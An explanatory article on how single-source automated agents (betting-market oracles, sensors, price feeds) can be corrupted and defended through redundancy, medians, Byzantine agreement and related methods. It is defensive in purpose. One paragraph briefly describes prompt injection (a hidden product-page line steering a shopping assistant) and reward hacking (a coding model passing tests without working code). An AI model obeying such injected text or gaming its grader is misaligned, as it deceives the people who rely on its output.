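# Safeguards for automated agents that act on a single data source

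## Agents that act on one source, and how the source can be corrupted

An automated agent is any system that turns readings into actions without a person approving each one. Examples include thermostats, autopilots, insulin pumps, trading programs, and AI models that read web pages and send email. Many of these agents get their most important input from a single source, such as a sensor, a data feed, a web page, or a grader (a model or program that scores an AI system's output). Anyone who can falsify that source can steer the agent without touching its software. Engineers have four main safeguards against this: redundant sources, anomaly checks, limits on actions, and circuit breakers. They built these largely to handle accidents, and it is harder to determine how well each one works against a person who knows it is there.

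### The Paris weather sensor

A suspected case from April 2026 suggests that an attack may need little equipment. Polymarket is a prediction market, where people trade contracts on future events, including the day's highest temperature in a given city. It settled its Paris contracts using a single weather station that Météo-France, the national weather service, runs at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the station's high for the day. On 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and started to fall, but then rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in twelve minutes while the humidity fell sharply. Mealha's *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win* reports that the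 6 April jump also took twelve minutes, but it dates the second jump to 19 April, probably by mistake, since that is the day Polymarket changed its source.

Unlikely bets paid out after both jumps. DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* reports that one account won nearly $14,000 on 6 April from a stake of $735. On 15 April another account staked $119 against 18°C being the day's high and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). A winning Polymarket contract pays $1, so this bettor paid about half a cent for each one, which means other traders had put the chance of the bet winning at roughly 1 in 180.

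There is a good deal of circumstantial evidence of tampering. NPR reports that the analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and that the winning bet was 20 times the size of that trader's usual wager. According to DL News, Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist whose company certifies weather data for insurers, had not seen weather do this on its own in 15 years of work. Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, had flagged both spikes to Météo-France, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. Météo-France then filed a complaint with the airport gendarmerie for tampering with an automated data processing system, citing physical findings on one of its instruments as well as the data. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket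 weather bets* notes that the sensor reportedly stands on a public road. People on weather forums suggested that the method was a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer, though nobody has confirmed the hair dryer.

The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May 2026 and gave it to OFAC, the French police office for cybercrime, according to *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (ANJ, 2026). In that document, ANJ, the French gambling regulator, was still writing in mid-July only that weather sensors "may have been hacked". It had just ordered French internet providers to block Polymarket's website, mainly for promoting illegal gambling, though *France blocks access to Polymarket website* (Kar-Gupta, 2026) lists bets open to manipulation among the regulator's concerns. Polymarket (2026) replied that it would challenge the block in France. The tampering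 remains a suspicion, which the owner of the instrument shares.

Polymarket's own remedy was to settle Paris bets on the station at Le Bourget airport from 19 April, so the bets still depended on a single station. Mealha notes that Polymarket left the earlier payouts final.

Someone who falsifies a Charles de Gaulle reading to win a bet also gives false data to everyone else who uses it. Hallali told Insurance Journal that pilots and controllers rely on the readings for takeoffs and landings, for choosing runways and for spacing aircraft. Hallali was watching the station because of parametric insurance, which pays out when a specified condition is met and requires no proof of loss.

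### From the world to the action and back

An attacker can interfere with a chain of steps that starts with a quantity in the world, here the air temperature at an airport. A source measures the quantity and publishes a reading. A decision rule turns the reading into a choice, here to pay whoever holds the outcome that matches the day's highest published temperature. The choice leads to an action, the payment, whose effect is that money changes hands.

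When a thermostat turns on the heater, the room warms and the next reading reflects the change. If someone holds an ice pack to the sensor, the reading stays low and the heater keeps running until the ice melts or somebody switches it off. In a control loop like this, the damage from a false reading can build for as long as the reading stays false, whereas in a betting market the damage happens once.

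Some Polymarket contracts settle without human involvement. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a family of contracts on cryptocurrency prices, some lasting only five minutes, that pay $1 if the closing price is at or above the opening price. A program on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) gets both prices from a price oracle, a service that reports prices to such programs, and pays the winners. Until 6 August 2026, each price was a single snapshot, so the reading at one instant could decide who was paid.

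Other contracts do involve people. Polymarket sends many of its questions through a system called UMA, which *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a deposit. If nobody challenges the proposal, it stands. If somebody does, holders of UMA's token vote, and the vote is final. The voters' job is to apply the contract's rule, so if the rule names one station, a voter who applies it faithfully has to give that station's number, even if its thermometer was wrong. No one is responsible for checking whether the air was really that warm, so the market relies on the station's reading as an automated agent would.

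### Faults and manipulations

A fault is a wrong reading that nobody intended, such as one caused by a drifting thermometer, a broken cable or ice blocking a tube. If someone caused a wrong or misleading reading in order to steer the agent, it is a manipulation. Liu and colleagues make a similar distinction for betting markets, between benign errors and manipulation. Benign errors seem to be common in those markets, since more than half of the challenges in their data arose because someone had proposed an outcome before the market was due to be resolved.

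Accidental faults and deliberate attacks both give the agent a wrong number, and it can't tell them apart. They differ in timing because an attacker can choose when to corrupt the source, so a low failure rate is poor evidence of safety against an adversary.

Suppose a thermometer gives a badly wrong reading on one day in 1,000. A fault would change the result of a particular bet only if it happened on the right day, pushed the reading upward, and pushed it far enough to beat the afternoon's peak. If the chance of all three is 1 in 10,000, an operator could multiply it by the cost of one wrong payout and correctly conclude that faults are not worth worrying about. But a manipulator picks the day, the direction and the size of the error in order to win money, so the chance that a manipulation falls on a day when money is at stake is close to 1.

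What decides how often manipulations happen is whether they pay. Roughly, an attack is worth making when

pG > C + qF

where G is the gain if it works, p the chance that it works, C the cost of trying, q the chance that the authorities catch the attacker, and F the penalty. Not one of these terms appears in a sensor's maintenance record. The station at Charles de Gaulle could have run for decades without a bad reading, and the record would still give no hint of what happens once a stranger can make $21,000 by warming it up. The terms also change without anyone touching the sensor. Every new contract, insurance policy or automated system that comes to depend on a source raises G.

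Designers who expect adversaries therefore state their requirements in money rather than as a failure rate. In the settlement scheme that Liu and colleagues propose, for example, voters put up a deposit, which they lose if a later review finds that they voted for a false outcome. A contested market goes to a vote only if the deposits needed to swing the vote are at least as large as the profit from swinging it. This safeguard depends on estimating that profit accurately, which is difficult because side bets elsewhere are hard to detect.

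### Routes to a false reading

The crudest method is to disturb the sensor. If the hair dryer story is true, the thermometer at Charles de Gaulle worked perfectly, but the air it measured was at 21.9°C only near the hair dryer. Hallali told DL News that holding a portable heat source near the housing for a few minutes would add several degrees and leave no obvious trace. Hallali pointed out that weather stations are built to measure the atmosphere, not to resist interference.

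An attacker who cannot get near the sensor may be able to forge its signal on the way to the agent. The standard example is satellite navigation spoofing. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from satellites in known orbits. It must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs at least four satellites. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a timing error of one microsecond makes the calculated distance to a satellite wrong by 300 metres.

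Satellite navigation signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground, and the format of the ordinary civilian ones is public, so spoofers can imitate and overpower them. They first transmit imitation signals aligned with the genuine ones, so that the receiver's output does not change. They raise the power until the receiver locks on to the imitation, then gradually shift the timing so that the receiver computes a smooth, plausible but false track. Jamming, which drowns the signals in noise, is cruder, and the user will usually notice the loss of position. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin spoofed the yacht *White Rose of Drachs* in an agreed experiment in the Mediterranean, without touching its equipment. The instruments on the bridge showed the yacht drifting off its planned line, and the crew's corrections took it off the line it had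 in fact been following.

Someone can also change what a sensor examines without tampering with the sensor or its signal. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a case from carbon markets, which pay landowners for carbon stored in their soil. Models estimate the amount from how the soil reflects light, and moisture affects the reflection. Seven of the eight models calibrated in the paper gave higher carbon readings for drier soil, so an owner who dries the site before the measurement is paid for carbon that is not there, even though the instruments work correctly and the readings are reported accurately.

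Would more instruments help? It depends on something quite specific. Write the reading of instrument *i* as

Yᵢ = θ + αᵢs + noise

where θ is the true carbon content, s is how much the owner has dried the soil, and αᵢ is how strongly that instrument responds to drying. If all the αᵢ are equal, drying raises every reading by the same amount, exactly as extra carbon would, and no vote or average can tell the two apart. Methods that throw out the odd reading assume an honest majority, and here there isn't one. Now suppose the responses differ, say α₁ = 2 and α₂ = 6, and the readings come in at 22 and 26. Leaving noise aside, two equations in two unknowns give s = 1 and θ = 20, and the trick is exposed.

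Song and colleagues prove that a payment rule that depends only on the reports, and never pays an honest owner less for more carbon, can detect and deter the manipulation if and only if the instruments respond to it by different amounts. They then applied a moisture shift to 37,280 European soil spectra. Methods that ignored the possibility of drying over-credited the owner by up to 57%, while the joint calculation stayed close to the true value. However, the joint calculation is less accurate when the owner is honest, its power to detect drying is modest, and no one has yet checked it on the same soil measured wet and dry. It also requires knowing the αᵢ in advance for every kind of interference that the owner might think of.

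Prices can be manipulated in the same way as soil. A trader who buys heavily in a thinly traded market raises the real price, and every feed then correctly reports the higher price.

Attackers can also target whoever publishes the reading. They can break into a news organisation's account and post a false headline, or they can pressure a journalist. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli reporter who said that Polymarket users had applied pressure to get a story about missile strikes changed. If a vote decides the reading, attackers can try to win the vote. Liu and colleagues explain how an attacker could profit from this. Once the true outcome of a bet is clear, the attacker buys contracts on the losing side for almost nothing, swings the vote to that side, and redeems the contracts at full value. Their example of a wrong settlement is a market from March 2025, with about $7 million in trading,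 on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. No qualifying agreement existed yet, but someone proposed "Yes", others challenged it, and "Yes" became the final outcome. The contracts paid according to the vote, even though the evidence against it was public.

Two other routes are specific to AI systems. The first is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a seller could hide a line in a product page telling a shopping assistant to recommend that product. The second can arise when an AI system is trained on a grader's scores, because the system itself may learn to exploit the grader. A coding model rewarded for passing tests can learn to pass them without writing a program that works. This can happen without an outsider's involvement or anyone's intent, because training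 reinforces whatever scores well. It is therefore harder to classify as a fault or a manipulation, but for practical purposes such errors belong with the manipulations because they cluster where the grader is weak instead of occurring at random.

### What authentication does

An obvious defense against false data is to authenticate each message. The publisher uses a secret key to compute a short code, such as a digital signature, from the message. The recipient checks the code, and the check fails if anyone without the key wrote or altered the message. If the message also contains a time or a serial number, the recipient can reject an old message that is sent again.

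Cryptographic authentication guarantees that a message came from whoever holds the key and that nobody has changed it since. It protects only against forgery in transit, and only for the data the publisher signed. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, attaches authentication codes to its civilian navigation messages, which carry the satellites' orbits and clock data. A spoofer without the key cannot forge a message that passes the check. But a receiver's position depends on when the signals arrive as well as on what they contain. An attacker can therefore shift the computed position by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them a few microseconds late, without altering any message.

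Signing data does not prevent the other ways of corrupting a source. If Météo-France had signed its reading of 21.9°C, the signature would have been valid, as would a signature on a carbon reading from a field that the owner had dried. An intruder who takes over a publisher's systems can often sign with the publisher's key, and a publisher who has been fooled will sign false data in good faith. A shop's genuine page can contain a customer review with instructions for an AI agent. A signature on a grader's inflated score would also be valid, because the score did come from the grader.

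Authentication is still worthwhile. Someone who forges messages over a network can work from another country and attack a thousand agents at once, whereas the person with the hair dryer has to be at the roadside. Blocking the easier, remote attack raises C and q in the inequality above. However, authenticated data can still be false, although people tend to hear the term as "true data".

### Four safeguards, and what an alarm costs

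Since no one can close every route, the remaining protection has to come from how the agent handles its readings. Redundancy acts at the source, with the agent reading the same quantity from several sources so that one bad source stands out or is outvoted. An anomaly check acts between the reading and the decision rule, comparing each new reading with the value predicted from earlier readings or a model of the system. An action limit acts between the decision rule and the action, capping the size, rate or running total of the agent's actions, whatever the source reports. A circuit breaker acts on the whole loop, suspending the agent, or the system the agent acts on, when a trigger condition holds.

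Any of the four safeguards might have changed the outcome in Paris. The reading didn't match those from neighbouring stations. The temperature rose 5°C in twelve minutes in the evening while the humidity plunged, which was odd enough for amateurs on a forum to notice. A cap on payouts would have made the attempt less attractive. Polymarket could also have held the money until Météo-France had inspected the station. According to Mealha, it had suspended the resolution of other bets until the circumstances were clearer, but it let these stand.

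Setting every check to be as strict as possible would produce too many false alarms. A check can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or stay silent when something is (a missed alarm), and moving its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. For example, if a station reports every six minutes, or 240 times a day, a check that wrongly flags one good reading in 1,000 produces a false alarm about every four days, or nearly 90 a year. If real tampering happens twice a year and the check catches it both times, about 98 alarms in 100 are still false, and the staff will soon learn to ignore them. Raising the threshold cuts the number of false alarms, but it also lets an attacker who knows the threshold send larger false readings without being detected.

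The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens to the system while the agent is stopped. A safe state is a condition in which the system can be left without harm during that time. A betting market has a good safe state because it can hold the money while the winners wait a few days. An insulin pump can be stopped safely only for a short while, because a patient who depends on it cannot go long without insulin. An airliner in flight has no safe state, because somebody has to fly the aircraft as soon as the autopilot disconnects, perhaps with the same bad readings on the display. Where stopping does harm, an attacker can cause that harm by setting off the alarm, which takes only a crude falsehood rather than a subtle one that gets past the check.

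## Comparing and combining several sources

Polymarket's Paris bets can still be manipulated after its switch to Le Bourget by anyone who can reach the thermometer there. Using several sources would make such an attack harder. The protection depends mainly on the number of sources relative to the number an attacker can corrupt, and researchers have worked out the exact numbers for several cases.

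### Two sources, then three

An agent with two thermometers can subtract one reading from the other and stop if the difference is too large. This comparison can show that something is wrong, but not which thermometer is faulty. Readings of 18°C and 23°C could equally come from a cool evening with a hair dryer at one station or a warm evening with an ice pack at the other. Two sources are therefore most useful when the agent can fall back on a safe state, though Boeing's revised 737 MAX software also compares two sensors, as a later section explains.

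The comparison also has to allow for differences between sources that nobody has tampered with. If each thermometer is accurate to within half a degree, two of them can differ by a full degree, so the alarm threshold has to be at least one degree. Someone who controls one thermometer can then report 19°C while the other reads 18°C, and an agent that averages the two will act on 18.5°C without raising an alarm.

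Two sources are enough to survive one failure if the agent can recognise the failed source, for example because it goes silent. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, notes that with failures of this kind an agent can lose all but one of its sensors and still have a correct reading, but an attacker has no reason to make a failure recognisable.

A third source can break the tie. If at most one of the three is corrupt and the honest ones give identical readings, then any two that match must be right. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) uses this case to show that the method depends on honest readings being identical. Real sensors are noisy, so all three readings will usually differ a little, and a difference no longer proves an attack. A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions,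 such as whether a door is open, but for temperatures and prices the agent needs a way to combine numbers that all differ.

### The median and its guarantee

The usual way to combine readings is to take their median. Suppose an agent has 2f + 1 readings, of which at most f are corrupt. The median is the middle reading in sorted order, with f readings on each side. If it were higher than every honest reading, the f readings above it would be too, so all f + 1 would have to be corrupt, but at most f are. By the same argument, the median can't be lower than every honest reading. It must therefore lie between the lowest and highest honest readings, whatever numbers the attacker chooses.

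Suppose five stations report temperatures of 17.9, 18.1, 18.3, 22.5 and 23.0 degrees, and someone has heated the last two. The median is 18.3, a reading from an unheated station. The mean is 19.96, almost two degrees above the unheated stations' average of 18.1, and the attacker can push it as far as they like. Changing 23.0 to 1,000 would raise the mean to 215.36 and leave the median at 18.3.

If the attacker also corrupts a third station, changing its reading from 18.3 to 22.4, the median becomes 22.4. With five sources, the guarantee covers any attack that corrupts at most two of them.

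Even when the guarantee applies, it only ensures that the result lies within the range of the honest readings. The median of the three honest stations alone was 18.1, so the attacker moved the result to the top of the honest range. That hardly matters when honest stations agree to within half a degree, but if they were scattered across a city and differed by six degrees, the attacker could shift the result much further. The designer also has to choose f in advance, and f is only meaningful if one event cannot corrupt several sources together, which the next section covers.

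When there are more than 2f + 1 sources, of which at most f are corrupt, an agent can do slightly better than the median. Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, study identical sensors that repeatedly measure a fixed quantity with random noise. Their best method averages each sensor's readings over time, discards the f highest and f lowest averages, and takes the mean of the rest. With this method, the worst-case chance of a large error shrinks fastest as readings accumulate. They also prove that keeping each sensor's full history, instead of just its average, gives no advantage, because an attacker can give false readings the same noise pattern that a good sensor would produce.

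### Sources that state their own error

Many instruments come with a stated accuracy, so that a reading of 18.0 means "somewhere between 17.5 and 18.5". Marzullo's method combines such ranges. Given n ranges, of which at most f fail to contain the true value, it finds the lowest and highest points that each lie in at least n − f of the ranges, and reports the interval between them. The true value must be in that interval, because every correct range contains it and there are at least n − f correct ranges.

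Suppose three thermometers give ranges of 17.5–18.5, 18.0–19.0 and 21.5–22.5, and at most one is wrong. The true temperature must lie in at least two of the ranges, so it is between 18.0 and 18.5, which is narrower than any of the three ranges. The third range doesn't overlap this result, so the third thermometer must be wrong.

The result is sometimes ambiguous. If the ranges are 17.0–18.2, 18.0–20.0 and 19.8–21.0, the first and third cannot both be right, but there is no way to tell which is wrong. The true value is either between 18.0 and 18.2 or between 19.8 and 20.0. The method reports 18.0–20.0, including the impossible values between 18.2 and 19.8, because the controlling program requires a single interval.

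A corrupt source can also do damage by reporting a very wide range. For example, two good thermometers that report 17.0–18.1 and 17.9–19.0 together put the temperature between 17.9 and 18.1. If a corrupt third reports 0–40, every point in either good range lies in at least two ranges, so the method returns 17.0–19.0, which is ten times as wide. A designer who knows how accurate each instrument should be can reject any range that is too wide, and then three sources are enough to handle one bad one. Marzullo shows that without this check, it takes four sources to ensure that the result is no wider than the range of some good source.

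An agent that receives a range instead of a number needs different rules. If a relief valve must open whenever the pressure in a vessel exceeds a limit, Marzullo would open it when any part of the range is above the limit, and accept that it will sometimes open unnecessarily. A catalyst that is safe to inject only above a minimum pressure should be injected only when the whole range is above that minimum. A train whose position is uncertain has to obey the speed limits of every stretch of track it might be on. In each case a wider range makes the agent more cautious, so an attacker who can only widen the range can still slow the train down.

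### When the participants must also agree with one another

So far, one agent has collected all the readings, but critical systems often run several computers in parallel and take a majority vote of their outputs, in case one fails. The vote works only if all the working computers start from the same input, and a faulty sensor can send them different values. Connecting them all to the sensor by one wire doesn't solve the problem, because a faulty sensor can produce a borderline signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1.

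*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem using an army. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order.

With one commander, two lieutenants and one traitor, unsigned messages cannot guarantee both that loyal lieutenants follow the same order and that they obey a loyal commander. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, but Lieutenant 2 claims the order was to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying and the commander is loyal, or the commander sent conflicting orders. Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so Lieutenant 1 must attack in case the commander is loyal. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who was told to retreat must retreat. A traitorous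 commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

Adding a fourth general makes the problem solvable. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant reports it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant has two true copies and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision.

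Coping with f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f generals were enough, three generals could each simulate f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

When messages are signed, a lieutenant can no longer misreport what the commander said. Lamport and colleagues show that the problem then has a solution for any number of traitors. However, participants must be able to tell when someone has failed to send a message, which requires a known maximum delay.

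The internet has no dependable maximum message delay, which is one reason why networks that sign every message still use 3f + 1 participants. If an agent waits for all n sources, f corrupt ones can stall it forever by staying silent, so it has to go ahead with n − f answers. But the missing sources may be honest and slow, so all f corrupt ones could be among those that answered. The median's guarantee requires at least 2f + 1 answers. Therefore n − f must be at least 2f + 1, and n must be at least 3f + 1.

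A solution to the Byzantine generals problem ensures that all non-faulty computers use the same value from a given sensor, but not that the value is correct. To tolerate both faulty sensors and faulty computers, a system needs several of each. The computers first agree on what each sensor reported, and then each applies the same rule, such as taking the median, to the agreed list.

### Systems that change over time

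The sources in these examples all measure one quantity directly. In a power grid or a chemical plant, different sensors measure different parts of a moving system, and a controller has to work out the state of the whole. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, determined how many corrupt sensors such a controller can withstand. They describe the system by

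xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ

yₜ = Cxₜ + eₜ

where xₜ is the list of numbers that describe the state at time t, A is the rule that takes each state to the next, yₜ is the list of sensor readings, C gives what the sensors should read in each state, and eₜ is whatever the attacker adds. The entries of eₜ are zero for honest sensors and can be anything at all for corrupt ones.

Fawzi and colleagues prove that a controller can recover the true state of a linear system despite any q corrupt sensors exactly when every nonzero starting state would, with no attack, eventually produce a nonzero reading in more than 2q sensors. The difference between two possible states of a linear system behaves like a state itself, so the sensors that can tell the two states apart are exactly those where this difference would eventually produce a nonzero reading.

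To see why this is necessary, suppose some nonzero state z affects the readings of only 2q sensors. Split those sensors into two groups of q. Let the first group give the readings that z would produce, and let all the other sensors read zero. The system could be in state z, with an attacker setting the second group's readings to zero, or it could be in the zero state, with an attacker forging the first group's readings. Both explanations require only q corrupt sensors and fit the same data, so no method can distinguish them. Conversely, if two different states can both explain the data with q corrupt sensors each, every sensor outside those two groups must fit both states. The difference between the states then affects at most 2q sensors, which is impossible if every nonzero state affects more than 2q.

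A vehicle moving at constant speed has three position sensors and two speedometers. Shifting its position by 100 metres along the road changes the position readings but not the speed readings, so only three sensors can detect the difference. Three is more than 2 × 1 but not more than 2 × 2, so the controller can correct for one corrupt sensor but not two. An attacker who adds 100 metres to the readings of two position sensors makes the third look faulty, and the speedometers can't show which is right. Someone who counted all five sensors would wrongly conclude that the controller could correct for two corrupt ones.

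Detecting an attack is easier than correcting it. To go unnoticed, an attacker has to make all the readings fit a false state, which means corrupting every sensor whose reading would differ between the true state and the false one. For detection, it is therefore enough that every nonzero state shows up in more than q sensors. Mishra and colleagues relate these conditions to the codes that computers use to detect and correct errors in stored or transmitted data. The conditions also cover the simple cases at the start of this section. Without noise, two thermometers can detect one corrupt reading and correct none, while three can detect two and correct one.

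Fawzi and colleagues show that the number of attacked sensors that can be corrected for is always less than half the total, and that for a system with n state variables, taking more than n rounds of readings doesn't raise this number. Almost all systems reach the maximum, so the vehicle is a special case. They also prove that if any control rule can keep the system stable despite attacks on its sensors, then the state can be recovered too, so a better controller can't get around the limit.

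The result is harder to use in practice because the ideal method looks for the smallest set of corrupt sensors that would explain the data. This problem is NP-hard, meaning nobody knows how to solve it quickly in every case. Fawzi and colleagues offer a faster method that minimises the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of corrupt sensors, but it needs a stronger condition to succeed.

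Noise is another difficulty. When one of three noisy sensors may be corrupt, Mishra and colleagues look for a pair whose readings stay consistent, over a long enough period, with the estimate calculated from that pair. This limits the average damage an attacker can do, but the controller has to wait for the evidence to build up.

These results also assume that the attacker always attacks the same set of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic when taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation. Ren and colleagues warn that if the set keeps changing, their estimator and the others they survey fail.

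### A claim to survive a corrupt majority

In *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, Wei Liu (2025) says that a controller can recover the state exactly even when more than half of its sensors are corrupt, and calls the earlier conditions too conservative. This seems to contradict a theorem, so the method's assumptions are worth examining.

For every possible set of corrupt sensors, the controller first calculates the state from the remaining sensors. One of these calculations excludes exactly the corrupt sensors, so it must give the right answer. But the controller still has to find that answer among the candidates. Liu acknowledges this and proposes looking for candidates that match.

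In Liu's main example, a system with four state variables has six sensors, four of which are corrupt. Any one sensor's history is enough to calculate the state, so there are six candidate states. The two uncorrupted sensors give the same state, whose first number is 25.2. The corrupt ones give states whose first numbers are about 432, 1,641, 3,404 and 14,837, so no other pair matches.

The corrupt sensors disagree because of the false signals Liu chose, which add roughly 2,000 to one sensor, roughly 3,000 to another, and a sine wave and a cosine wave to the remaining two. These signals are unrelated to how the system behaves. An attacker with a model of the system could instead choose a false starting state, simulate the system from there, and make all four sensors report the simulated readings. Four candidates would then agree on the false state and only two on the true one. The simulated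 false state would also pass Liu's second method, which checks whether each candidate changes over time as the system's equations require.

Liu argues that an attacker would find it very hard to make the methods fail, because it would have to know the system's equations and control the sensors at every step. Mishra and colleagues, and Ren and colleagues, assume that the attacker knows the equations. Ren and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. By that standard, the earlier limit still applies, and Liu's methods protect against a weaker attacker. The methods could still be useful against faults, because sensors that break independently are unlikely to agree on the same false state.

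A designer who knows in advance which sensors are sound can detect corrupt ones even when they make up half or more of the total. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) starts from a set of sensors the designer trusts. It calculates every state consistent with their readings and with known limits on the noise, then flags any other sensor whose reading none of those states could produce. If the assumptions hold, a flagged sensor is certainly corrupt, however many others are. A sensor that passes may still be corrupt, because a false reading goes undetected if one of those states could produce it. The method also depends entirely on the trusted sensors being secure.

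### Layers of medians in price oracles

More money probably depends on medians in price oracles than in any other kind of system. Networks run by Chainlink, the largest provider, secured 68% of the value that depended on oracle services in May 2025 (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Validity Is Not Enough*). Chainlink says it combines prices in three layers. Data companies collect trades from many exchanges and calculate an average price weighted by trading volume. Each node (a computer run by an independent operator) takes the median of the prices from several data companies. The network then takes the median of the nodes' answers, which is the price that programs on the blockchain receive.

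When each node reports the median of its sources and the final price is the median of those reports, one compromised data company or node cannot set the price. But a median of medians is easier to capture than a single median of all the inputs. If three nodes each have three sources of their own, an attacker can control the final median by corrupting two sources at each of two nodes, or four of the nine. Controlling a single median of all nine would require corrupting five. If the nodes buy from the same data companies, the attacker needs even fewer.

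Not every feed has all the layers, either. Chainlink's *Price Feeds* warns that some rely on a single data source.

Zhai and colleagues examined how tight the median's guarantee is in practice. The Chainlink network that reports the price of ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, has 31 nodes and tolerates ten corrupt ones, which fits 3f + 1. In each round, one node acts as leader and collects signed prices from the others. Once it has 21, it waits briefly for more, then sorts the prices, and the median becomes the official price.

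A corrupt leader could raise the median by choosing which prices to list. If ten of the 31 nodes are corrupt and report prices above every honest one, the median of all 31 prices is the 16th lowest of the 21 honest prices. But the list needs only 21 entries, so the leader could leave out the ten lowest honest prices, and the median would then be the highest honest price. The guarantee would still hold, since an honest node reported that price.

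How much this matters depends on how much the honest prices differ. Nodes use different data sources and check them at slightly different times, so their prices diverge when the market moves quickly. In 84,097 lists recorded between March 2021 and June 2025, honest prices differed by as much as 13.13% of the price of ether. Zhai and colleagues calculate that corrupt nodes could have shifted the official price by up to 8.47% without breaking the guarantee. They estimate that a single shifted price could have a financial effect of roughly $100,000, and that the total could run into millions. These estimates come from simulating attacks on historical data and are not evidence that any node cheated. The simulations show that an attacker would do best to wait for a volatile market.

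### What redundancy costs

More sources cost more to buy and maintain, and reaching agreement among them takes more messages and time. In the procedure that Lamport and colleagues give for unsigned messages, the last round alone takes 6 messages for four participants, 120 for seven and 3,024 for ten, although combining messages reduces the number. Tolerating each additional faulty participant also adds a round of waiting. They conclude that reliability against arbitrary faults seems to be "inherently expensive", and that the only way to reduce the messages and time required is to assume that some kinds of failure won't happen.

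Modern systems have greatly reduced the delay. *Chainlink Offchain Reporting Protocol 3.0* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2025) reports delays in the low hundreds of milliseconds over the internet. The nodes agree on a result before sending it to the blockchain, because a single Ethereum transaction can cost tens or hundreds of dollars.

Redundancy also gives a system new ways to stop. The protocol that Breidenbach and colleagues describe may stop producing reports if a third or more of its nodes are corrupt or offline, though it won't produce an invalid report as long as fewer than a third are corrupt. According to Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model*, when too few nodes respond, the previous answer stays in place on the blockchain. An agent that doesn't check the price's age will keep acting on the old price. The oracle described in RedStone's *data flow* also requires a minimum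 number of submissions, but rejects any that are too old.

An agent that compares sources will also stop when they disagree for harmless reasons. If a sensor gives a bad reading on one day in 1,000, an agent that stops whenever two such sensors disagree will stop on about two days in 1,000. Adding a third sensor costs more but lets the agent keep running when one of the three is wrong.

Sources that measure slightly different things will disagree more often, including when the agent most needs to act. Chainlink gives the example of a lending program that checks its main price against an average over a recent period. If the market falls by 50%, the average lags behind, the two prices disagree, and the program suspends the automatic sales of collateral (liquidations) that protect its lenders. By the time the average catches up, the collateral may be worth less than the loans. Chainlink sells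 an alternative to this check, so it has an interest in pointing out the problem, but any agent that compares a fast source with a slow one faces the same risk.

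## Why separate sources fail together

The median's guarantee holds only while at most f sources are corrupt. With three sources, f is 1, and if the sources fail independently, two will rarely be wrong at once. But a single event, which engineers call a common cause, can corrupt two of the three and make the median wrong. Common causes are often the main reason redundant systems fail, so the number of sources is a poor guide to an agent's safety until someone has worked out what the sources share.

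### The beta-factor model

Suppose a sensor is wrong on one occasion in 1,000, so p = 0.001. If two such sensors fail independently, both are wrong on p², or one occasion in a million. Safety engineers usually correct this figure with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975 and which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call perhaps the most common approach across industries. The factor β is the share of a sensor's failures that come from a cause affecting all the sensors together. Each sensor then fails on its own with probability (1 − β)p and along with the others with probability βp, so the chance that both of two sensors fail is about

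(1 − β)²p² + βp

With β = 0.05, the first term is about 0.0000009 and the second is 0.00005, so the total is about fifty times what it would be if all failures were independent. Nearly all of the total comes from the second term, even though 95% of each sensor's failures are independent of the other's.

If each sensor became ten times more reliable, double failures would be 100 times rarer if sensors failed independently, but only about ten times rarer with β at 0.05, because the second term contains p rather than p².

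A third identical sensor hardly helps. The chance that all three are wrong is about (1 − β)³p³ + βp, which is 0.0000500, less than 2% below the 0.0000509 for two. If the sensors failed independently, the third would cut the chance by a factor of 1,000. If the agent takes a majority vote, any of the three possible pairs can mislead it by being wrong together, so the chance of a wrong majority is about 0.0000527. The third sensor still lets the agent keep running when one fails, but it doesn't protect against a common cause. As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the common-cause term is the same however the sensors vote.

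This follows from the model's crude assumption that a common cause always disables every sensor. In practice it may disable only two of three, and the third could then help if the agent used it well.

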